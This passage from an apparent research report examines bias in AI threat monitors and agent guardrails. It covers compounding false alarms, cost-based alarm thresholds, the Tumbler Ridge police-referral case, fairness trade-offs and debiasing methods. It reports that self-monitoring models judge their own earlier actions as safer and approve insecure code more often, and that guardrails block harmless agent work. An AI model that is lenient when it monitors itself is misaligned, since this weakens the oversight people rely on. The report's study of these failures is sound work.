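A profile can also change what the agent does. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) found 506 cases in which agents with different social identities made different choices in everyday tasks. For example, to reserve a childcare place, agents with Native American or Pacific Islander personas more often texted the provider instead of using an online portal. A guardrail that is stricter about text messages than portals would raise more false alarms for one group, even if it ignored identity.

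### How small gaps grow

If a harmless task goes through *n* checks, each with an independent chance *f* of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The table compares two groups whose false positive rates differ by half a percentage point.

| Checks in the task | Tasks interrupted, *f* = 0.5% | Tasks interrupted, *f* = 1% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
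| 1 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 9.6% | 4.7 |
| 50 | 22.2% | 39.5% | 17.3 |
| 200 | 63.3% | 86.6% | 23.3 |

At 50 checks, the gap between the groups is about 35 times as large as at one check. The ratio between them shrinks as tasks get longer, though, because almost everyone gets a false alarm in very long tasks. The second group still gets twice as many alarms, averaging two per 200 checks compared with one, so an auditor should count alarms as well as interrupted tasks.

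The gap grows like this only if the cue affects every check. If the recipient's name appears just in the payment, and raises the chance of a false alarm at that check from 0.5% to 5%, the share of 50-step tasks interrupted rises from 22% to 26%. Some checks are much more error-prone than others. In tests on robots and other agents that act in physical settings, *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found that Llama Guard raised false alarms in 18.39% of cases when it checked the plan and 2.68% when it checked what the agent perceived. A cue in the plan could therefore have a larger effect than the same cue elsewhere.

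The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely. Toles and colleagues gave models two versions of each question, with different documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the second version wrong 76% of the time when it had got the first wrong, but 7% of the time when it had got the first right. The other six models showed the same pattern, though more weakly.

Suppose a guardrail has a 1% false positive rate, and all of its false positives come from the 5% of tasks that contain a name that triggers it at a fifth of the checks. Then about 5% of 50-step tasks are interrupted, instead of the 40% expected if errors were independent, but each interrupted task has an average of ten false alarms. Correlated errors concentrate the harm on a few people, and the same supplier may face false alarms every month.

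Correlation also makes it harder to recover from a false alarm. Anthropic's guardrail wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. Anthropic says a false alarm usually leads to one retry, because the agent receives the reason for the block and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the agent stops and asks a human. If it is running where it can't ask anyone, the system ends the task.

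If false alarms are independent and occur at a rate of 1%, the chance that three given checks in a row all raise one is one in a million. If each false alarm had a 76% chance of being followed by another, like Gemini's errors in the mortgage test, the chance would be about one in 170. An agent can often rewrite a risky command, but it can't change the name of the person it has to pay, so a false alarm triggered by the name could recur when the agent tries again.

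Even with retries, false alarms can prevent a lot of useful work. In *AgentGuard* (2026), adding a guardrail to Claude Code raised the share of adversarial steps that the agent handled correctly from 25.0% to 62.7%, but lowered the completion rate for harmless work from 49.0% to 42.0%.

### Labels about the agent

A guardrail may also have access to the acting model's name, developer or country of origin. An agent has no race or religion, so being stricter with a Chinese model is not the same as discriminating against a Chinese person. The extra strictness may be reasonable if that model has a poor safety record. Researchers can still borrow the method of the shooter task by keeping an action fixed and changing only the label. A different verdict would show that the label affected the guardrail's decision, but not whether the guardrail would treat people from that country differently. Such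 an effect would mainly harm the agent's users, who may come mostly from one country.

The best evidence on such labels comes from models that judge text. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models rated how much they agreed with 4,800 statements on social and political topics. Each model rated every statement under ten conditions, including with no stated source, attributed to a person from a particular country, and attributed to a particular AI model.

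Saying that a language model had written the text changed average agreement by less than one percentage point. Attributing it to "a person from China" had a larger effect and lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement fell most in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, by 6.2 points overall and 24.4 points on international relations.

The models' explanations suggest that they treated writers as sharing their government's views. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the writer was "a person" and 0% when the writer was "a person from China". Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of public healthcare also fell when the writer was American. These scores measure agreement rather than danger, but a guardrail could make a similar mistake by treating a harmless action as suspicious because it doesn't fit a stereotype of the user.

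Newer models also react to labels. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in four documents from 0 to 10, changing only the filename. On average, "Document_from_Chen" scored at most about 0.05 points lower than "Document_from_Sergey". But Gemini scored the Chen version 0.35 points lower on a book extract and 0.24 points higher on an exam answer, so opposite effects nearly cancelled out, as in the police-dispatch audit.

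Researchers have also tested whether models favor their own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models judged sets of story ideas that they or other models had selected. When the judges didn't know the source, their apparent preference for their own selections disappeared once the researchers accounted for quality and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. But calling a selection "your own" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its score by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, whichever model had made it. Popov found no consistent preference of this kind among the three newer models.

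The evidence in *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), which tested models that monitor their own actions, is more worrying for guardrails. Simply telling a model that it had written something had little effect, but models rated an action as safer when it appeared in their own earlier turn of the conversation than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. In one test, this made them five times as likely to approve insecure code.

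The models also became worse at telling good work from bad. When GPT-5 rated its own code, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.99 when it did the rating in a new conversation to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same response. This bias leads to missed threats, not false alarms, and it depends more on where the action appears in the conversation than on a named identity.

A judge model's explanations are unlikely to reveal these effects. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that labels such as "human" and "LLM" changed models' verdicts, but the models almost never mentioned the labels in their explanations.

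### A direct test

No published study appears to have tested whether demographic cues change the verdicts of guardrails that monitor AI agents. Researchers could apply the crossed design to recorded agent tasks, such as paying invoices and updating customer records. For example, the agent could pay the account on file in the harmless version of a payment task and a new account listed in an unverified email in the dangerous version.

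They could then swap names from several groups into the request, the user's profile, the tool call or the returned data, changing only one at a time. Comparing the groups' error rates for each location would show where the cue has the most effect. Writing the same name in two scripts would separate the effect of the name from the effect of unfamiliar characters.

A second experiment would let the agents respond to the guardrail's blocks. It would measure how many harmless tasks each group's agents complete, how often blocks repeat and how often a human has to step in. The researchers should calculate margins of error by resampling whole tasks.

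Researchers could use the same recordings to test whether labels about the agent affect the guardrail's verdict. They could attribute identical actions to an unnamed model, a real one, or invented models from different countries. An invented model has no safety record, so if changing its stated country changed the verdict, the guardrail would be relying on an association with the country instead of evidence about the model.

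## How should unequal costs of error set the alarm threshold?

Even an unbiased monitor makes mistakes, so its operator has to set the alarm threshold by deciding how many false alarms to accept for each additional threat caught. If the monitor is biased, the threshold also affects how many people the bias harms.

### The cost rule

Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm, C_FN the cost of a miss, and *q* the probability that the threat is real, given everything in the case. Flagging is a mistake only if the case is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *q*) × C_FP. The expected cost of not flagging is *q* × C_FN. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

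*q* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the operator should flag cases that are more likely than not to be real threats. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to a 1% probability of a real threat.

C_FN should include only the harm that the alarm could prevent. If a police visit would stop one planned attack in four, the cost of failing to report a planned attack is a quarter of the harm the attack would do.

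In signal detection theory, the same rule applies to the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is in threatening cases than in harmless ones. Multiplying this ratio by the odds of a threat before anyone looks at the case, *p*/(1 − *p*), gives the odds afterwards. The best cut-off is therefore a likelihood ratio of

[(1 − *p*)/*p*] × [C_FP/C_FN]

where *p* is the base rate. Rare threats push the cut-off up, and costly misses push it down.

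Correll and colleagues' shooting game is a convenient example because its point values are known. Relative to the right decision, a false alarm loses the player 25 points (−20 instead of +5) and a miss loses 50 (−40 instead of +10). Half the targets are armed, so the best cut-off is a likelihood ratio of ½. Dividing the natural logarithm of this ratio by d′, which was about 2.5 for the students with the shorter time limit, gives a criterion of −0.28 for every target.

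The students' criterion was −0.24 for Black targets and 0.03 for white ones. If the only goal was to score points, their threshold for Black targets was nearly right, and they were too reluctant to shoot white targets. A gap between groups shows that race affected the decision, but we can tell which group's threshold was wrong only by knowing the costs of each error. Few people would want a police officer or a threat monitor to use the costs set by the game.

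### When threats are rare

Suppose a service handles a million conversations, of which 10 contain real threats. A monitor that detects 90% of threats and has a false positive rate of 0.1% would raise 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one in 100 alarms would be correct.

Whether that is acceptable depends on what the operator does with a flag. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, this monitor has a d′ of about 4.4, and its cut-off is at a likelihood ratio of about 52. By the formula above, that cut-off is best only if a miss is about 1,900 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be reasonable if a flag leads a reviewer to spend a few minutes on the case. If a flag leads to a police visit, the operator is treating about 1,900 needless visits as no worse than one missed threat.

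The operator could raise the cut-off until half the flags were correct, but the monitor would then catch only about 48% of the threats. A second check that uses more information works better. If reviewers read the surrounding conversation, dismiss 99% of the false alarms and keep 90% of the true ones, about 8 true alarms and 10 false ones remain.

### A different threshold for each action

An operator can respond to the same case in several ways, and the harm from a mistake depends on the response. The ratios in this table are made up. Each is the number of mistaken responses that would be as bad as failing to act on one real threat.

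| Action | Effect on a harmless user | Ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the case | The company keeps a record of a private chat | 9,999 | 0.01% |
| Send it to a reviewer | A stranger reads the chat | 999 | 0.1% |
| Refuse to answer | The user gets no help with that request | 99 | 1% |
| Ban the account | The user loses the service and perhaps past work | 19 | 5% |
| Report to the police | Officers may question, search or arrest the user | 9 | 10% |

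When weighing each action, the operator should count only the effects it adds to those of milder actions. If the chatbot has already refused a request, banning the person who made it prevents only the harm that the refusal would not have stopped. The ban may prevent very little if the person can open another account.

The police row is the most debatable. Someone who thinks stopping a shooting is worth 999 needless police visits would set that threshold at 0.1%, the same as for review. Even then, it would make sense to review the case first, because a review takes little effort and may clear the user.

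Companies already use different standards for different actions. OpenAI, for example, has a stricter test for police referrals than for bans, and may notify a teenager's parents about signs of acute distress. It hasn't published how likely violence must be before it takes any of these steps.

### What happens to bias when the threshold moves?

Suppose mentioning a mosque raises a text's score by 0.4 standard deviations. The number of extra false alarms this causes depends on where the operator sets the threshold.

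| False positive rate without the cue | With the cue | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 8.9 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.1% | 0.36% | 0.26 | 3.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.045% | 0.035 | 4.5 |

A stricter threshold reduces the number of extra false alarms a cue causes but makes harmless users with the cue more likely to be flagged relative to other harmless users. Among a million harmless users who mention a mosque, the cue causes about 89,000 extra false alarms at the most lenient threshold in the table and about 350 at the strictest. At the strictest threshold, the monitor is 4.5 times as likely to flag these users as it is to flag other harmless users. A company could truthfully report that its bias affects very few people while its critics truthfully report a large disparity. Readers need both figures, and they need to know what happens to the people flagged.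 The ratio keeps growing because the tails of a bell curve thin out quickly, and it might level off with other score distributions.

Strict thresholds also make bias harder to find. By the sample-size formula for independent cases, an auditor needs about 240 harmless cases per group to detect a difference between false-alarm rates of 10% and 19%, but about 5,400 for rates of 0.1% and 0.36%. Police referrals probably have the strictest threshold, so they could have the largest ratio between groups' false-alarm rates and still be the hardest decision to audit. An auditor with access to the scores can avoid much of this problem by directly measuring how far they shift between groups.

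For the monitor with a d′ of 4.4, a bias that shifts the threshold by 0.4 lowers the likelihood ratio needed for a flag by a factor of almost six. The operator is in effect treating a false alarm about someone who mentions a mosque as about one-sixth as bad as a false alarm about anyone else. The same shift would be correct if threats were almost six times as common among people who mention mosques.

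### Tumbler Ridge and the cost of a miss

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, then five students and a teacher at a school, and then herself. OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025. A lawsuit cited in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) gives the reason as "gun violence activity and planning".

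After a human review, OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to the Canadian government that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

The monitor raised an alarm in June, and the case met the threshold for a ban but not for a police report. A more sensitive classifier would not have changed that decision, though better detection might have caught the second account.

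According to the lawsuits, two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account thought the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. Newer complaints allege that the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI says that public relations played no part and that the executive named in the complaints was not involved. If the plaintiffs are right, the problem was more who applied the threshold than the threshold itself.

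By November 2026, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, brought by victims' families, survivors, the local school district and the government of British Columbia (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026). One plaintiff cites a California case that established that psychotherapists must protect people their patients threaten, and argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the US Constitution's free speech protection covers conversations with chatbots.

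The judge has since refused to keep the shooter's chats sealed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Their release could let outsiders assess how strong the evidence was.

OpenAI has also made its criteria for police referrals more flexible. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account under the new criteria if it were discovered today. OpenAI promised to reassess the thresholds of its automated systems periodically. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April and that British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary" but "grossly insufficient".

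The shooting shows how terrible a miss can be, but the right threshold also depends on how many harmless accounts look like this one and on whether the police would have prevented an attack that came eight months later. In March, Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to reassess, for possible referral to the police, every message it had flagged in the past year, as Osman reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026). Publishing how many cases the new criteria would send to the police, and how many of those users later proved dangerous, would make the number of similar but harmless accounts easier to estimate.

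### The cost of a false accusation

The people harmed by a false alarm are less visible than the victims of a shooting. A report to the police can lead to a search, an arrest or weeks in custody, and some of the harm remains even if the police later clear the person. Officers who expect an armed suspect may arrive ready to shoot. People who use a chatbot like a diary, including those who would have accepted help, may stop writing about violent thoughts.

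A false referral may do more harm to some groups, for example if police encounters are more dangerous for Black people or if a report could threaten an immigrant's right to stay. Under the cost rule, this would be a reason to require more evidence before reporting people in these groups, which is the opposite of shooter bias. Equal false positive rates therefore do not guarantee equal harm, although setting different thresholds for different groups raises its own problems.

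Lawsuits may push companies to report too many users to the police. By September, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over harm to users and others, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026). A wrongly reported user may never learn why the police came, and is much less likely to sue. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore give false alarms too little weight.

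Suppose the operator of the monitor in the rare-threat example decides that misses are ten times as bad as it had thought. At the new best cut-off, the monitor detects 96.5% of threats instead of 90%, and its false positive rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.52%. In a million conversations, it would catch fewer than one extra threat on average and raise about 4,200 extra false alarms. If mentioning a mosque still added 0.4 standard deviations to the score, the false positive rate for harmless people who mention one would rise from 0.36% to 1.5%. The ratio between the groups' false positive rates would fall from 3.6 to 2.9, although the bias would harm more people.

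### When there are too few reviewers

Review capacity can change the alarm threshold without anyone deciding to change it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the millions of ChatGPT messages it had to review.

Suppose the monitor sends about 1,000 cases to reviewers who have time for 500. If they take cases in order of arrival, they will see about half of the 9 real threats. If they start with the highest scores, they will see 8.6 on average. But ranking cases by score has the same effect as raising the cut-off, so it also widens the ratio between groups.

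Bias can then harm public safety too, because false alarms about one group can crowd out real threats from everyone else. If half the users mention a mosque and this adds 0.4 to their scores, their false alarms fill most of the 500 places. The reviewers would see 89% of the real threats from those users and 79% from everyone else. Without the bias, they would see 86% from both groups.

Hiring more reviewers would allow a lower threshold for review, but not necessarily for police referrals. The police also have limited capacity, and officers who receive mostly false alarms may stop taking referrals seriously.

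### Why some kinds of equality conflict

An operator that wants to treat groups equally has to decide what should be equal. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used an identity that links a monitor's false positive rate *f*, miss rate *m*, precision *v* and base rate *p*:

*f* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*)/*v*] × (1 − *m*)

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and miss rate, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose, for example, that each group has 10,000 people, with 1,000 real threats in group X and 2,000 in group Y. These base rates are far higher than any chatbot company would see.

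| What the operator makes equal | Group | Hit rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate and false positive rate | X | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| | Y | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| Hit rate and precision | X | 80% | 2.2% | 80% |
| | Y | 80% | 5% | 80% |
| False positive rate and precision | X | 90% | 2.5% | 80% |
| | Y | 40% | 2.5% | 80% |

No imperfect monitor that catches any threats can make all three equal. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, describes a conflict between false positive rates and precision alone. The last two rows show that those two can be equal if the hit rates are very different, but few people would accept missing 60% of the threats from one group to achieve this.

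*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores. Suppose a monitor gives everyone in two groups of 1,000 people a score of either 10% or 50%, and the scores are accurate in both groups, so half the people who score 50% are real threats. In the group with a base rate of 20%, 250 people must score 50%, and 125 of them are harmless. In the group with a base rate of 30%, 500 must score 50%, and 250 of them are harmless. The average score of a harmless person is then 16% in the first group and 24% in the second, although a given score means the same risk in both.

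Equal precision and equal miss rates conflict with equal false positive rates even when real threats are rare. If one group's base rate is one in 100,000 and another's is two in 100,000, keeping precision and miss rates equal requires a false positive rate twice as high in the second group.

None of this justifies flagging a message with "mosque" and clearing the same message with "church". The theorems concern groups that differ in how often their members are dangerous. The two versions of a minimal pair have the same label, so a monitor can treat them identically. Treating them differently could be justified only if the cue itself were evidence of danger.

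### Equal error rates or equal scores?

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalizing hit rates and false positive rates across groups, a standard they called equalized odds. They also proposed a weaker standard for decisions such as loans, which requires only that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in every group. The equivalent for a threat monitor is an equal false positive rate across groups, because harmless people are the ones with a claim to be left alone.

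The case for equal false positive rates across groups is that a harmless person shouldn't face a higher risk of a ban or a police visit because other members of their group are dangerous. The public can also check the operator with a simple comparison of the rates. But a gap can arise even when the monitor doesn't react to group membership, for example because one group writes more dark jokes. To close the gap, the operator might have to flag people in the other group on weaker evidence, or require stronger evidence before flagging people in the group that jokes more. Improving how the monitor handles jokes would avoid that choice, but may not be possible straight away.

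The main alternative is calibration, which requires a score to mean the same thing in every group. If a monitor gives a 5% chance of violence, about 5% of such cases should be real threats, whoever the user is. The cost rule depends on this because it compares a probability with a threshold. If 5% of the cases with that score are real threats in one group but only 1% are in another, reviewers will treat people differently without knowing it. Classifier scores and the percentages that language models state are often inaccurate as probabilities, so the operator has to check them against outcomes.

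Calibration is not enough on its own. A monitor that ignored every message and scored each person at their group's base rate would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish between people in the same group. If the labels are biased against a group, the scores can match them perfectly and still overstate the danger that group poses.

Rozado compares group standards like these with individual fairness, the view that people should be treated the same regardless of group. Rozado tested 20 language models on choices between two people, including which suspect to arrest and which of two posts to remove. In these unfavourable decisions, no model chose one ethnic group significantly more often than another. But the models had to choose someone each time, so the test can't show how much evidence they would need before flagging a person.

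A threat monitor can reasonably combine calibrated scores with one threshold for everyone, as long as the operator checks each group's false positive rate. If those rates differ widely, the operator should look for biased labels, misread dialects and reactions to demographic cues rather than adjust the groups' thresholds until the rates match.

### Should a group's base rate count as evidence?

Applied strictly, the cost rule implies using everything that predicts danger. If one group had twice the base rate of another, the best cut-off for its members would be half as high. Supporters can point out that all prediction relies on facts about other people. A message about buying a gun counts as evidence only because of what other people who wrote such messages later did.

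But people choose to buy a gun, whereas they rarely choose their race, and they shouldn't have to hide their religion to avoid suspicion. The conversation may also contain most of the information that a person's group would provide. Once someone has written that they have a gun and will shoot their manager tomorrow, knowing their religion adds little.

Giving each group its own cut-off may improve accuracy only slightly, even if the base rates are known. Suppose the monitor with a d′ of 4.4 screens a million conversations from each of two groups. The groups average 10 threats per million conversations, but the rate in one is twice the rate in the other. A miss is again 1,900 times as bad as a false alarm. Using the best cut-off for each group would reduce the total harm from errors by less than 2%, but the monitor would be 1.7 times as likely to flag harmless people in the group with the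 higher base rate as those in the other.

Nobody has reliable base rates of planned violence among chatbot users by race or religion. An operator would have to estimate them from arrests or its own past flags, and both depend on whom police and monitors were already watching. If a monitor checks one group more closely, it will find a larger share of that group's threats than of other groups'. Treating those counts as base rates would seem to justify checking that group even more closely.

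The shooter task removes this complication by arming half the men of each race, so a player who needs less evidence to shoot a Black man cannot justify it by the base rate in the game. An operator that uses group membership as evidence would need to know the real base rates and show that the cue still predicts danger after the monitor has accounted for the rest of the conversation.

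## What reduces the bias, and at what price?

A remedy has to match the fault. Cancelling the effect of a word like "mosque" corrects a shifted criterion, but it won't help a monitor distinguish jokes from threats in a dialect it can't interpret. Researchers have tried remedies mainly on toxicity filters, image filters and general-purpose chatbots, so we can only infer how well these remedies would work in a threat monitor.

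### Training on matched pairs

An early toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) tried three ways to close such gaps. "Blindness" replaces every identity term with the same placeholder, so the two sentences look identical to the classifier. Counterfactual augmentation adds copies of the training comments with the identity term swapped and the label unchanged. Logit pairing adds a penalty to the total error that training tries to minimise:

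Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

Here *J* measures how far the prediction *f*(*x*) is from the correct label *y*, *g*(*x*) is the score expressed as log odds, and *x*′ is the same comment with a different identity term. For the two sentences about gay and straight people, the log odds are 3.9 and −3.9, so the penalty is 7.8 times λ. Training can reduce the penalty only by bringing the two scores closer together, and training toward the label "not toxic" lowers both scores.

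Garg and colleagues found that blindness and logit pairing reduced the gap without harming overall accuracy. The effects on group error rates were mixed. Some versions passed more harmless comments but caught fewer toxic ones, and others did the reverse. The operator also has to list the identity terms in advance, and groups missing from the list may get no protection.

The penalty does damage when the two versions deserve different scores. "That's so gay" is often an insult, while "That's so straight" isn't. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (2021) gives other examples, such as a post claiming that women lie about rape, which depends on a stereotype about women. To avoid this problem, Garg and colleagues also tried applying the penalty only to harmless training comments, which usually stay harmless whichever group they mention. The problem should be smaller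 for threat monitors, because a plan to shoot a manager is equally dangerous whether the writer goes to a mosque or a church.

Training on pairs suits a shifted criterion, and it could also repair some faults that look like weak sensitivity. Hy4 Preview, for example, missed hateful statements about women but recognised the same words about other groups, so it had already learned most of what it needed. The penalty can't help when the monitor misreads a joke regardless of who tells it.

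OpenAI used a form of augmentation on a 2024 moderation model. According to OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers*, the company filled in templates like "[subject] is selfish" with either a demographic group, to make a hateful example, or an object such as a black blanket, to make a safe one. Adding 69,000 of these sentences to an earlier version of the model raised its average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551 out of 1, on a measure that combines precision and hit rate. OpenAI says it reduced bias "to some degree". These templates teach a model that "black" can describe a blanket, but they don't supply harmless sentences about Black people, which the Wikipedia classifier lacked.

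General-purpose models need a different version of the method because they write free text. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) began by showing that ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a reward model scores a chatbot's answers, improves the answers overall but widens the differences in quality between demographic groups. The reward model contributed to this by giving the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a white person or a man.

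Demir and colleagues built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender, and labelled each pair by whether the difference mattered to the answer. Where it didn't, they trained the model to give equally good answers to both prompts. One of their methods takes the answers to the "male" prompt, rewrites them to refer to a woman, and uses a reward model to score them under the "female" prompt alongside the answers written for it. Any bias in how the reward model scores that prompt affects both sets of answers, so it cancels out of the comparison. They report that their methods narrowed the gaps without lowering overall quality, and that the model still adapted its answers when race or gender was relevant.

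An operator could train a language-model judge on pairs of cases in a similar way. This would be simpler in that two verdicts are easier to compare than two essays. But Demir and colleagues studied the quality of answers rather than judgements of danger, and their pairs did not cover religions or dialects.

### More dialect in the training data

The best test of a remedy for dialect bias is a retraining experiment by Kim and colleagues. They trained a text filter with the same architecture as NSFW-T, the filter that over-flagged African American and Chicano English. Every training set had about 4,150 prompts, and only the share in dialect changed. The table shows the gap between each dialect's false positive rate and the rate for standard English, averaged over five dialects and ten training runs.

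| Share of training prompts in standard English | Ordinary training | Balanced batches | Balanced batches, worst-group objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.47 points | – | – |
| 99.5% | 5.24 | 3.00 | 2.93 |
| 99% | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 17% (all six varieties equal) | 0.00 | – | – |

The filter trained only on standard English classified 95% of the test prompts correctly, and nearly all its errors were false alarms on dialect prompts. Its accuracy for the worst-served group was 68%. Training on equal amounts of each variety eliminated the gap.

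Balanced data is hard to collect for many dialects, so Kim and colleagues also tested two substitutes. The first, balanced batches, repeats the few available dialect prompts so that the filter trains on them as often as on standard ones. The second, a worst-group objective called GroupDRO, concentrates training on whichever group has the highest error. Nearly all of the improvement came from the balanced batches, though results varied so much between runs that even this benefit is uncertain. The collapse appeared in some runs but not in others with the same training method, so an operator has to audit the particular model it deploys.

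The remedy is probably harder than this experiment suggests. When 99% of the training set was standard English, about 42 dialect prompts were enough to almost eliminate the gap. But the harmless prompts all came from one collection of image captions and the toxic ones from another, and a single model translated both into dialect. A filter can score close to 100% on such a test by learning what each collection looks like. Threats are much harder to distinguish from dark jokes, and 42 examples probably wouldn't teach a monitor the difference in five dialects.

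More data also won't help if the labels are wrong. If annotators mistake an idiom for a threat, extra examples of the idiom teach the monitor to repeat the mistake with more confidence. Sap and colleagues found that annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when told it was in African American English. Relabelling with people who know the dialect should therefore correct a criterion that the monitor learned from bad labels, but the experiment measured only the labels and did not retrain a classifier on them. Relabelling is also slow, and it requires a small number of dialect speakers to read a lot of violent text.

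Practice also seems to reduce bias in people, but the effect is less lasting. The students who practised the shooting game lost the bias in their criterion, but it had returned by the next session two days later. The bias in their speed never changed.

A classifier has the advantage of keeping what it learned until someone retrains it, but the bias can come back if the operator retrains it on past flags from a biased monitor. The students' errors evened out even though race still affected their underlying judgments, and a retrained monitor could likewise give equal verdicts but unequal scores. The gap would then reappear in the verdicts when the operator moved the threshold. An auditor should therefore compare scores within pairs after any retraining.

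### Changing a model while it runs

Activation steering changes a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent text at each layer, without retraining the model. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) used 7,000 tweets in the dialect, each with a standard English translation, and averaged the difference between the two versions' activations to get a "dialect direction". The researchers then added some of this direction to the activations in four layers. They chose these layers by testing where the model's preference for standard English arose.

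The experiments covered six open models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. Before steering, Phi-4 gave the same sentiment label (positive, negative or neutral) to both versions of a tweet 74% of the time. Steering raised this to 86%. Across the six models, steering raised agreement by 4 to 14 percentage points, compared with at most 5 from light retraining. When a tweet began in African American English, the steered models were also 18 to 24 percentage points more likely to choose an ending in the same dialect.

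The side effects were mostly small. Accuracy on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic changed by no more than 2.5 points. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose on standard English by less than 5% in five models but by 19% in Phi-3.

This is weak evidence for using steering in a threat monitor. The main experiments didn't test threats or toxicity. Even after steering, Llama 3.1 70B gave different labels to the two versions of 35% of the tweets. Agreement between labels also doesn't show accuracy, since a model that called every tweet neutral would have perfect agreement. And the method pushes a model towards writing in the dialect, which is useful in a writing assistant, but a monitor needs to disregard the dialect when it judges danger. Steering might correct a shifted criterion, but it seems less likely to teach a model idioms it never learned.

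Another option is to constrain each word as the model writes out its reasoning. *COFT* (2026) reports that, on two older models, this reduced bias by 20% to 40% compared with the strongest competing method. This approach might suit a monitor that explains its verdicts. Operators should also check for biases they weren't trying to fix, because *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) warns that reducing one targeted bias can make others worse.

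### Hiding the cue

A monitor can't react to a cue it never receives. Hiding listed identity terms from the monitor, known as blindness, guarantees equal scores for sentences that differ only in one of those terms. But Garg and colleagues point out that it fails when more than one word differs, as in "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple". A model can also infer the group from signals the operator hasn't hidden.

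The greater danger is that hiding the demographic cue removes evidence. Suppose a user writes that he hates Muslims and wants them gone, and two days later asks when Friday prayers at the local mosque finish and which door people leave by. The second message alone could come from someone picking up a relative, but the two together are alarming. If the operator replaces "Muslims", "Friday prayers" and "mosque" with a general placeholder, the monitor can't tell whether the user is asking about the same people he said he hates.

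Numbered placeholders would preserve some of this information. If "Muslims" becomes "members of group 1" and "mosque" becomes "group 1's place of worship", the text still shows that the target is the same group without identifying it. The monitor would still be unable to use background knowledge about the group, such as the date of a past attack on a mosque that the user wants to commemorate.

Names are safer to hide because they rarely change what a message means. A payment guardrail could receive "recipient 1", with a note that the name matches the account on file. The operator would have to check names against sanctions lists separately. Hiding names would stop a guardrail from reacting to an Arabic name, but it could still react to an Arabic address or an invoice in Arabic.

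Dialect is in the grammar of every sentence, so hiding it means rewriting the message. An operator could have one model translate each message into standard English before the monitor judges it. This might help with both faults, because translation would remove the features the monitor associates with danger and put idioms in plainer words. But if the translator misreads an idiom, the monitor can't detect the error. The steering study's objection is that translation erases the dialect without removing the prejudice against it.

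A translator may also fail to translate the messages that matter most. The steering study lost only 16 of 17,495 ordinary tweets to the translator's safety filter and other failures. But Kim and colleagues translated toxic prompts, and had to leave out those that GPT-5.4 refused to translate into all five dialects. A monitor should therefore keep the original message and treat a failed translation as a reason for review.

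### Telling the monitor to ignore identity

An instruction is the easiest remedy because an operator can add one in a minute to any monitor that follows a prompt. But small classifiers usually can't follow instructions.

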